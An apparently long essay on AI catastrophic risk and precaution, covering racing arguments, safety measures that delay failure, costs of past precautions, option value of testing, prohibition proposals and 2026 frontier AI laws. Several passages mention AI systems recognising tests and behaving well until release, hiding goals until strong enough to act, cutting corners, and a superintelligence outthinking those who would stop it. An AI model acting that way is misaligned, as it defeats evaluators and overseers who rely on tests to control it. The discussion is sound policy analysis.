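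The calculation assumes that competition does not affect how careful the companies are. If the race led both to take less care, and their risks rose to 25% and 40%, the total risk would be 31%, and the world would be slightly safer if the careful company left. Leaving might also reduce the pressure on the rival to hurry. If the rival then spent several more years on safety and halved its risk to 15%, the world would be safer than with both companies racing at their original risks of 10% and 30%.

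Any developer can use this argument. Two companies may each believe that they are the more careful one, and at least one of them is wrong. A company that takes the argument seriously should therefore want an outsider's opinion of its safety record. It should also be willing to stop if its rivals stop, because the argument justifies continuing only while they continue.

### Safety measures that postpone a worse failure

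Even a measure that makes AI safer in the short run might do harm overall. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. They present the comparison with AI as a puzzle, and the argument has four premises:

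1. AI will fail badly at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to think that safety measures can't keep ahead of the danger. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Safety also needs precision, while a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. And if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, attack will still sometimes be ahead for a while, possibly long enough to cause a disaster. These are good reasons to expect accidents, but weaker reasons to think that a failure on this scale is certain, because if the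 risk shrinks fast enough over time, one may never happen.

The second premise depends on what happens after the first failure. As an illustration, let AI become more powerful every year for 50 years, so that a failure in the first year does one unit of damage, a failure in the second year two units, and so on. Safety measures cut the chance of failure from 50% a year to 10%. The first failure then comes after about ten years instead of two, and is about five times as bad. But the expected damage over all 50 years can go either way:

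| Effect of a failure on AI development | Total damage without safety measures | Total damage with them |
|---|---|---|
| Ends it for good | 2 | 10 |
| Sets it back to the beginning | 49 | 41 |
| Changes nothing | 638 | 128 |

With these numbers, safety measures do harm only if a failure ends AI development for good. If damage grew much faster, in proportion to the square of the number of years, safety measures would also do harm if a failure forced developers to start over. They would still help if development continued unchanged after a failure.

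Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case like the one in the bottom row. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be worse. They accept this but reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster might make a later one less likely.

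Whether an early failure would end AI development matters even more if late failures are final. Suppose an AI failure could kill everyone, but only from year 30 onwards. If any earlier failure ended development, safety measures would raise the chance of reaching year 30 from almost nothing to about 5%. If earlier failures had no effect on development, AI would reach year 30 with or without the measures, and they would lower the chance of a lethal failure in the following ten years from 99.9% to 65%.

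In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that anyone should rely on accidents to stop AI. The paper comments on an article by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. The accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to destroy humanity. And a regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to protect others.

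The third premise is true of only some safety measures. A technique that makes models reliable enough to sell, and so attracts money for stronger ones, is much like chalk, which helps a climber go higher. Preparing hospitals for an engineered virus is more like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of that kind unless they speed up AI. The distinction is useful even to people who reject the argument.

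The story of the climber also leaves out an obvious option, persuading her to come down. If a fall is certain and gets worse with height, a bystander should try that first. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as one possible consequence of their argument. For anyone who accepts their premises, a ban makes more sense than withholding safety measures while AI development continues.

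### Harm that builds up gradually

People who watch for one sudden disaster may miss a slower one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions could include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, none of which would threaten humanity on its own.

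Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system seemed robust and small failures did not lead to stricter rules. Then reserves fell too low and a shock spread from bank to bank. When risk accumulates, accidents are therefore less likely to serve as warnings, because the system copes with each one until it suddenly fails.

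Gradual harm can also escape precautionary rules, just as a dangerous project can when a company divides it into small steps. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the precautionary principle does not settle whether to judge AI releases one at a time or together. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

Adding up the individual risks may not be enough either. Imagine ten power companies that adopt the same AI system to control their equipment. The system has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would shut down every company using it at once, and the network can survive the loss of any seven. The first seven companies to adopt the system add nothing to the risk of a general blackout, but the eighth raises it from zero to 1%. Someone who reviewed the eighth company alone would miss this increase,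 because the company would look no different from the first.

The reply is to assess the whole network and decide how much total risk is acceptable before approving any part of it. Since 2008, central banks have done something similar by testing how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Doing this is harder for society as a whole, because nobody knows how many companies, courts and newspapers can come to depend on the same few models before the danger becomes serious.

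The weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. The world's banks recovered from the 2008 financial crisis, with a lot of public help. If a collapse left billions of people alive, they could rebuild unless something stopped them. Lasting tyranny might stop them, since a government could acquire its powers through steps that each looked reasonable, then use those powers to prevent anyone from taking them back.

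### The cost of precaution in earlier cases

The best-measured example of harmful precaution is Japan's nuclear shutdown. In March 2011 a tsunami led to a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and within 14 months Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies switched mostly to imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because higher prices led them to use less heating.

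Neidell and colleagues studied Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. Regions had depended on nuclear power for between 0 and 44% of their electricity, so electricity prices rose more in some than in others. By the end of 2014, they were up by 38% in the Tokyo region and 14% in Okinawa. Because the government regulated prices, local demand did not drive these differences. The researchers first found that a 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3%. They then compared death rates in the same city and month across years, and found that cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. This effect appeared only below freezing.

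Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher prices caused about 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. These cities have 28% of Japan's population, so if the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total was more than 4,500. For comparison, a newspaper's survey of local authorities attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around the plant, and one projection was that radiation would eventually cause 130 deaths. Neidell and colleagues conclude that stopping the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident.

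That conclusion depends on extrapolating to the whole country, since the 1,280 extra deaths are slightly fewer than the 1,362 deaths from evacuation and radiation combined. Oil was also expensive in 2012, so the shutdown probably caused only part of the rise in prices. The abstract of the later journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), reports the extra deaths but not the comparison with the accident.

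Closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths it caused are better compared with the deaths it could prevent than with those from the accident that had already happened. On the national estimate, the shutdown caused more than 1,100 deaths a year. To save as many lives, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 14 months. This strengthens the case against the shutdown, unless a much worse accident was possible. Most of the deaths from the Fukushima accident were also caused by a precaution, the evacuation.

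Germany's decision to give up nuclear power seems to have had a similar result. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, economists put the cost of the phaseout at $12.2 billion a year and its benefits at no more than $2 billion. Germany replaced much of the lost power by burning more coal.

These cases count against some versions of precaution more than others. Taleb and colleagues exempt small-scale nuclear power from theirs. Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures, and a shutdown that causes more deaths than it prevents is unlikely to qualify.

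Golden rice was delayed rather than withdrawn. Scientists engineered it to supply vitamin A, because a lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. To study why India had not approved the rice, the agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used a model in which a government may rationally put off an irreversible decision because it might learn something by waiting. The model could explain the delay only if the government believed that approval carried costs of at least $199 million a year. They estimated that India lost 1.4 million years of life over about a decade because of the delay.

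Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* repeated the figure and described the rice as ready except for regulatory approval. The estimate depends heavily on the rice having been ready. If it still needed work, or if farmers and families would have been slow to accept it, opponents were responsible for less of the loss. In *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered their critics and kept their main conclusion that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy years of life.

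### Warnings that proved right

Other cases suggest that governments are usually too slow. The two volumes of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (the second published in 2013) contain case studies of hazards that people could have dealt with sooner. The first volume covers asbestos, which has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from the cancer mesothelioma.

Researchers for the second volume also examined 88 cases that someone had called false alarms, and found that only four clearly were. For the first volume, the agency had looked for cases of unnecessary precaution and found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. One possible case it left for later was the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000.

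Finding only four clear false alarms among 88 cases is impressive, because critics of precaution might have chosen these cases themselves. But the other 84 dangers were not necessarily real, since a case that scientists have not settled does not count as a clear false alarm. The 88 cases are also not a random sample of all warnings, because warnings that people soon forgot are unlikely to appear in any list.

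A precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good, so the count of false alarms can't show that precaution is nearly always beneficial, which is how PreventionWeb, a website about reducing disaster risk, summarises the finding. Radiation is dangerous, so Japan's shutdown would not count as a false alarm, yet it probably caused more deaths than it prevented. The European Environment Agency and Neidell and colleagues can both be right, because the agency asked whether dangers were real, while Neidell and colleagues asked how much harm came from avoiding one.

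### When a failure could be final

The most useful lesson from Japan for AI is that people who give up a technology use something else, which has its own dangers. A country that banned AI from medicine would still have human doctors, who make mistakes. The deaths caused by the ban would also be hard to see. Nobody could name a patient whom an undeveloped drug would have saved, just as nobody can name a person who died because electricity was expensive.

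The numbers carry over to AI much less well. With eight billion people alive, a precaution that causes 1,100 deaths a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by more than about one in seven million. So even a policy that was plainly a mistake for nuclear power could be justified for a technology that might kill everyone. But if AI could prevent most deaths from disease, a long delay would lead to far more deaths than Japan's shutdown did. And nobody can tell whether a policy reduces the risk of extinction by one in seven million, so people could use a calculation like this to justify almost any precaution.

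The record also can't include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. We can only learn from it how often people were too slow to deal with hazards they survived. A late response to asbestos was much better than none, since it still protected people who had not yet breathed the dust. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, a late response would be useless. This makes early action more valuable for AI than for asbestos, but it doesn't make the warnings about AI any more likely to be true.

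Mistaken precautions can be easier to correct. Japan allowed a reactor to restart in August 2015, too late for people who had already died of cold. A ban on advanced AI might be equally easy to lift if governments had to renew it every few years, but it would be much harder if the ban depended on a world authority that nobody could remove.

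## Delay, testing and resilience as forms of precaution

A society that is unsure whether to develop superintelligence can delay the decision and try to learn more first. Economists have worked out when such a delay is worthwhile. Their results help in judging the AI rules that governments have adopted or are considering, since few of these rules would permanently ban the technology.

### What an open option is worth

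*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that people should be more reluctant to do something they can't undo if they expect to learn more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) works through a simple version of Arrow and Fisher's model, in which someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that a town can build on a meadow this year, next year or never. With houses on it, the land is worth 10 a year. As a meadow, it is worth 8 this year. Next year the meadow will be worth 16 if a rare plant turns out to grow there and 2 if not, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

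| Plan | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never build | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Wait, then decide | 8 | 13 | 21 |

On average, houses are forecast to be worth more than the meadow in both years, so a town that expected to learn nothing would build now. But a town that waits can build if there is no rare plant and keep the meadow if there is. Building now gains 2 this year but carries a 50% chance of losing 6 next year, an expected loss of 3, so the town should wait. This holds even if the town doesn't dislike risk, because the calculation uses only averages.

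Waiting is worthwhile here because the town can't undo the building and will get information that could change its decision. It should build now if it could cheaply knock the houses down, or if no new information were coming. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

Launching a superintelligence could be at least as irreversible as building on the meadow. It is less clear that waiting would provide useful information. On the existing-people view, delay is also irreversible for everyone who dies before the cures arrive.

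### How much delay a test is worth

Suppose a superintelligence has an 80% chance of being safe, and one period of testing would show for certain whether it is. Extinction is worth 0, the present 1 and success 10. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. A society that tests first can launch a safe system and shelve a lethal one, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 if the delay itself does no harm. If the delay reduces the value of success by a share *c*, testing first is better when 8 × (1 − *c*) + 0.2 is more than 8, which requires *c* to be less than 2.5%.

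If success is worth only 1.2, launching now is worth 0.96 and refusal is worth 1, so society should refuse to launch an untested system. Testing is better than refusal as long as 0.96 × (1 − *c*) + 0.2 is more than 1. This holds until the delay reduces the value of success by about 17%, from 1.2 to 1, which makes success worth no more than refusal.

We can convert these shares into years of delay by assuming that each year removes 0.75% of the benefit, which is the share of the world's population that now dies each year.

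| Value of success | Largest cost worth paying for the test | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 22 years |
| 2 | 12.5% | 17 years |
| 10 | 2.5% | 3 years |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8 months |

The more valuable success would be, the smaller the share of that value we should give up to run the test. If the AI fails, the test saves only the present world, which is worth 1 no matter how good success would have been.

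The result changes if developers can repair a system that fails the test. If they could always do so without further delay, waiting would guarantee success and would be worth losing 20% of the benefit, whether success was worth 2, 10 or 50. A very good future is therefore a reason to hurry only if failing the test means losing that future. People who expect safety research to succeed eventually should accept a much longer delay than people who think a dangerous system will stay dangerous.

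Futures worse than extinction also make the test more valuable. If the average failure is worth −10 and success is worth 10, society should accept a delay that forfeits up to 27.5% of the benefit, instead of 2.5%.

A less reliable test is worth less. If half of all lethal systems would pass, the acceptable cost falls from 2.5% to 1.25% when success is worth 10, and from 17% to 6% when it is worth 1.2. When success is worth 1.2, society should not launch even a system that has passed if the test catches fewer than one lethal system in five. Tests of AI may be unreliable because a capable system could recognise the test and behave well until its release.

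### When expected learning is a reason for restraint

The town had to choose whether to build, but many decisions about AI are about how much of it to use. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied this kind of choice in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. In their model, people use a possibly toxic product in two periods, and the harm depends on their total use. Scientists learn more about how toxic it is before the second period.

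Knowing that better information is coming can lead people to use a product either more or less at first, because it has two opposing effects. People will be able to adjust their later use, which makes them better off on average and less worried about using the product now. But their later use will also depend on what they learn, which makes their future more uncertain, and people often prepare for an uncertain future by using less now.

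Which effect is larger depends on prudence, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. For several important kinds of risk, the prospect of learning reduces early use only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. With a constant gamma, prudence at consumption *c* is (gamma + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is gamma/*c*, so gamma must be below 1 to meet this condition.

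In a simulation with gamma at 0.5, early use fell from 10 with no information to 4 in the most informative case, and to below 2 when earlier exposure was also irreversible. With gamma at 2, better information increased early use if exposure was reversible, and could raise or lower it if exposure was irreversible.

A gamma that strengthens one economic argument for caution about AI can weaken another. In Jones's models, a gamma of 2 or more makes a singularity a bad bet at even a modest risk of extinction. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, the same gamma means that the prospect of better science can be a reason to use more of a suspect product now. With the lower gamma that Lashkari found in studies of what people pay for safety, larger risks of extinction look acceptable, but expected learning is a reason for restraint.

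Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the condition on gamma is sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning may support restraint in more cases than those that meet the condition. They also consider the known exceptions rather special. The dispute doesn't affect all-or-nothing choices like the town's, because new information is useless to someone who has already acted and can't go back. It therefore matters more for how quickly companies and schools come to rely on ordinary AI than for whether to launch a superintelligence.

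### Adopting AI gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, but the harm appears only at some unknown time. Some sectors then switch back, while others are unable to. For example, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after these had clearly proved bad for learning.

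A sector should switch once the immediate gain is larger than the product of three things:

- the chance that the harm is about to appear
- the chance that the sector couldn't switch back
- the loss from being stuck with the new technology

In this model, the case for delay comes entirely from irreversibility. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, the second number would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

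Society learns whether the technology is harmful simply by watching for harm. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, the harm takes an average of 20 years to appear. After 20 years without any harm, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If harm did appear, half the sectors that had adopted the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. The example also assumes that the old technology improves by 2% a year.

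| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Acemoglu and Lensman give only the time to full adoption, as about 40 years and almost 60. The other figures follow from their formula.

In the model, adoption should take longer when the new technology improves faster. The safest sectors should start using it sooner, because it soon outperforms the old technology, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer, for two reasons. The model makes damage proportional to capability, so a technology that improves faster also does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. *Astronomical Waste* made the same point about delays in settling space.

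In the test example, a better future was a reason to wait less because the loss stayed fixed as success became more valuable. Here, the possible loss grows along with the possible gain. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a forecast or a recommendation for superintelligence. The harms in the model include disinformation and mass unemployment, which leave an economy in which most sectors can still recover. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate however few sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman grant that early use might teach people more, which would favor experimenting in a few sectors. Watching for harm works only if the dangerous system is already in use, so twenty years without serious harm from today's chatbots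 would be weak evidence about a superintelligence that nobody had built.

In the model, a company that suffers only part of the damage it causes will also adopt the technology too early. The wrong sectors may go first as well. A social media platform, for example, could profit from disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. Taxing each sector for the expected damage its companies ignore would solve both problems. A uniform tax would slow adoption but could not change which sectors go first, while a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses could.

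Taxes and lawsuits can't make companies pay for the risk of extinction. US agencies value a life at $10 million. At that value, a 1% risk of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $800 trillion, about twice the world's wealth. No company could pay such a tax, and after extinction nobody could sue. Liability can also discourage useful products. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

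### Prohibition until superintelligence is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

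This is a proposal to wait for a test, with a requirement for consent added. Its value therefore depends on how likely the consensus is ever to come. Suppose again that launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that success is worth 10. Launching is then worth 8. If the prohibition ends in a safe launch with probability *q* and otherwise preserves the present, which is worth 1, it is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*). It is better than launching only if *q* is above 78%, even if nothing is lost by waiting. If success is worth 2, *q* must be above 60%. If success is worth 1.2, the prohibition is better even if it never ends.

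Supporters of a prohibition can reply that humanity doesn't need superintelligence for most of the benefits. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, argued that controllable AI tools could cure diseases and drive scientific discovery. If such tools raised the value of life without superintelligence from 1 to 5, and success is worth 10, the prohibition would need only a 60% chance of ending in a safe launch. The break-even risk between launching and refusing forever would fall from 90% to 50%. This may be the best argument for prohibition that doesn't depend on a very high estimate of the risk. But more capable tools may also be closer to the systems that the prohibition is meant to stop.

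Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, also wants every country to license AI systems and require companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe and controllable. A guarantee is a much stricter standard than a low probability of harm, and no developer could meet it if it were taken literally. A regulator would have to set an acceptable level of risk instead, and the statement doesn't suggest one. His other demands include criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

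Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. This is sensible if the next failure might leave no chance to recover, since the evidence governments were waiting for would come too late to use. The argument is weaker if failures are likely to become more severe gradually, because each would give governments better evidence about what to forbid.

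A prohibition also has to bind competitors and allow inspectors to detect violations. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that "pausing AI" could mean stopping the training of larger models, improvements to existing ones, all AI research or wider use. Developers might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. If governments stopped only the training of new models, companies might compete even harder to sell the ones they had.

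The essay argues that the most convincing reason for a pause is that safety research could catch up. It expresses more doubt that society would use the time to adapt, because governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change. It still calls for research on verification and argues that a verified pause should be among the options.

### Duties for the largest developers

The laws in force mostly let developers build what they like, but require the largest to assess dangers and disclose information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The details of the American laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

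| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
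| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |

These laws decide whom to regulate mainly by the size of the model or its developer. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can check such numbers without agreeing on the probability of extinction. But size is only a rough guide to danger, and better algorithms could produce a dangerous model with less computation.

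SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This puts an explosion at a chemical plant in the same category as the end of humanity. The broad definition makes the law acceptable to people who doubt that AI could kill everyone, but it gives developers no reason to treat extinction as worse than a large accident. The law also sets no limit on how much risk a developer may take. A developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, and the public may decide that the explanation isn't good enough.

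The penalties are small compared with the stakes. Under the RAISE Act, the fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be covered. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the European Commission can restrict a model's market access and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to keep a model off the market is closer to precaution than a fine after the event.

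Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislators weakened SB 53 by dropping safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. What remains can still be useful for learning, because incident reports and audits provide the information that makes delay worthwhile. The laws do not provide the delay itself, so a government that learned something alarming would need other powers to act on it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, note that how California carries out the law will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

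California may go further. On 7 December 2026 state senator Josh Becker and attorney general Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which is still a proposal. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the bill combines transparency duties with limits on the computing resources that organisations can use. Unlike SB 53, it is meant to control the pace of development as well as reveal its dangers.

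### Measurable risks and resilience

*It's 2030 and we fucked up* favours narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks over broad ones based on hypothetical risks. For example, a developer can test whether a model helps people design a dangerous virus and, if so, stop it from giving that help. The author worries that broader limits would reserve the best systems for a few people. Wide release has also taught developers about risks, while systems that only a laboratory or an army uses can more easily fail unnoticed.

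This approach assumes that there will be measurable signs before the worst outcomes happen. The author believes there will be, because current models cut corners instead of secretly pursuing goals of their own, and thinks careful monitoring during training would probably reveal a change. If so, narrow limits keep most of the benefits, and developers can tighten them in time. But if a model could hide its goals until it was strong enough to act on them, a rule that ignored hypothetical risks would miss the most important risk, because nobody would have measured it.

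The essay recommends other defences alongside restrictions. It treats a model's refusal to discuss bioweapons as a way to gain time, because freely available models will eventually have the same knowledge. It argues that governments should use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect new viruses early, and prepare vaccines and protective equipment. In computer security, the author expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, since it can find and repair faults in software that hospitals and small organisations can't afford to maintain.

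Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. On this view, the best and worst outcomes are both further away than they seem, and institutions have time to adapt.

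Resilience has several advantages over delay. It doesn't postpone any cures, one country can start without waiting for its rivals, and better vaccines would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. Resilience can also be worth as much as a good test. In the earlier example, with success worth 10 and a 20% risk of extinction, a perfect test raised the value of the gamble from 8 to 8.2. Protection that cut the risk from 20% to 18%, without any delay, would raise it by the same amount.

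But resilience helps mainly against disasters that leave people able to respond. Stocks of vaccine would do little against the danger MIRI describes, a system that could outthink everyone who tried to stop it. Heavy spending on resilience therefore makes sense if most of the risk comes from terrorism, accidents and gradual disruption. If most of it comes from a rogue superintelligence, resilience is still worth supporting because it is useful in other cases, but it can't substitute for preventing the launch of such a system.

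### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life oblige states to regulate AI. If they are right, governments are not free to do nothing. The paper also finds that existing rules do not meet this duty. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, doesn't specifically address extinction. Neither does the EU AI Act, though it requires that people be able to switch some systems off.

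Lawyers dispute the legal status of the precautionary principle. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to rule on whether it had become part of general international law. The appeal to the right to life has better support. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on that right when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster, although no one could identify the people climate change would kill.

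The argument is weakest where it relies on general agreement that the risk of extinction is above zero. If that were enough, states would have a duty to act against almost any imaginable catastrophe, which is the problem with Manson's catastrophe principle. The argument is stronger if the threat must also be realistic, as extinction from AI is. The right to life also protects people who will die of diseases that AI might cure. A court that took this right seriously would have to weigh those deaths against the risk of extinction, and the law has no rule for doing so.

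Enforcement is also difficult. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, but in the same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, as Aguirre recounts. An international duty may help campaigners in national courts, but it is unlikely to stop a powerful country that denies being bound by it.

### The case for regulating later

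The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argued the opposite in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It said precaution would make AI slower and more expensive to develop, leading to fewer useful products, less growth and weaker national security. It wanted governments to encourage innovation by default and deal with problems as they arose.

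That was reasonable advice for most AI systems in 2019, which did narrow tasks such as recognising images. If one worked badly, its owner could withdraw it and compensate the victims. The advice depends on being able to correct mistakes, so it doesn't apply to a system that might kill everyone the first time it fails. The advice still applies to most uses of AI today, and someone who wants strict rules for superintelligence can consistently want light ones for software that reads X-rays.

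Opponents of early regulation can also use the argument about keeping options open. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations, so a decision to regulate is hard to reverse. A government that expects to learn more about AI may therefore have a reason to wait before regulating. The argument is strongest when the harm from waiting is small and repairable. When the harm could be extinction, a bad regulation is much easier to undo than the harm a good one would have prevented, especially if the regulation expires unless legislators renew it.

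Time-limited measures can also restrict the regulation of AI. In June 2026 two US House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By December, nobody had formally introduced the bill, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would set up a federal framework and stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, so it could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

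Three years is a long time given how quickly AI capabilities are changing, even if it is short for most laws. If a serious warning came in the first year, California could not respond with stricter rules for developers, so any such rules would have to come from Congress. A bill could instead override state laws only while federal regulators had the power to halt a dangerous system. Companies would get the same uniform rules, and the government could still respond to a warning.
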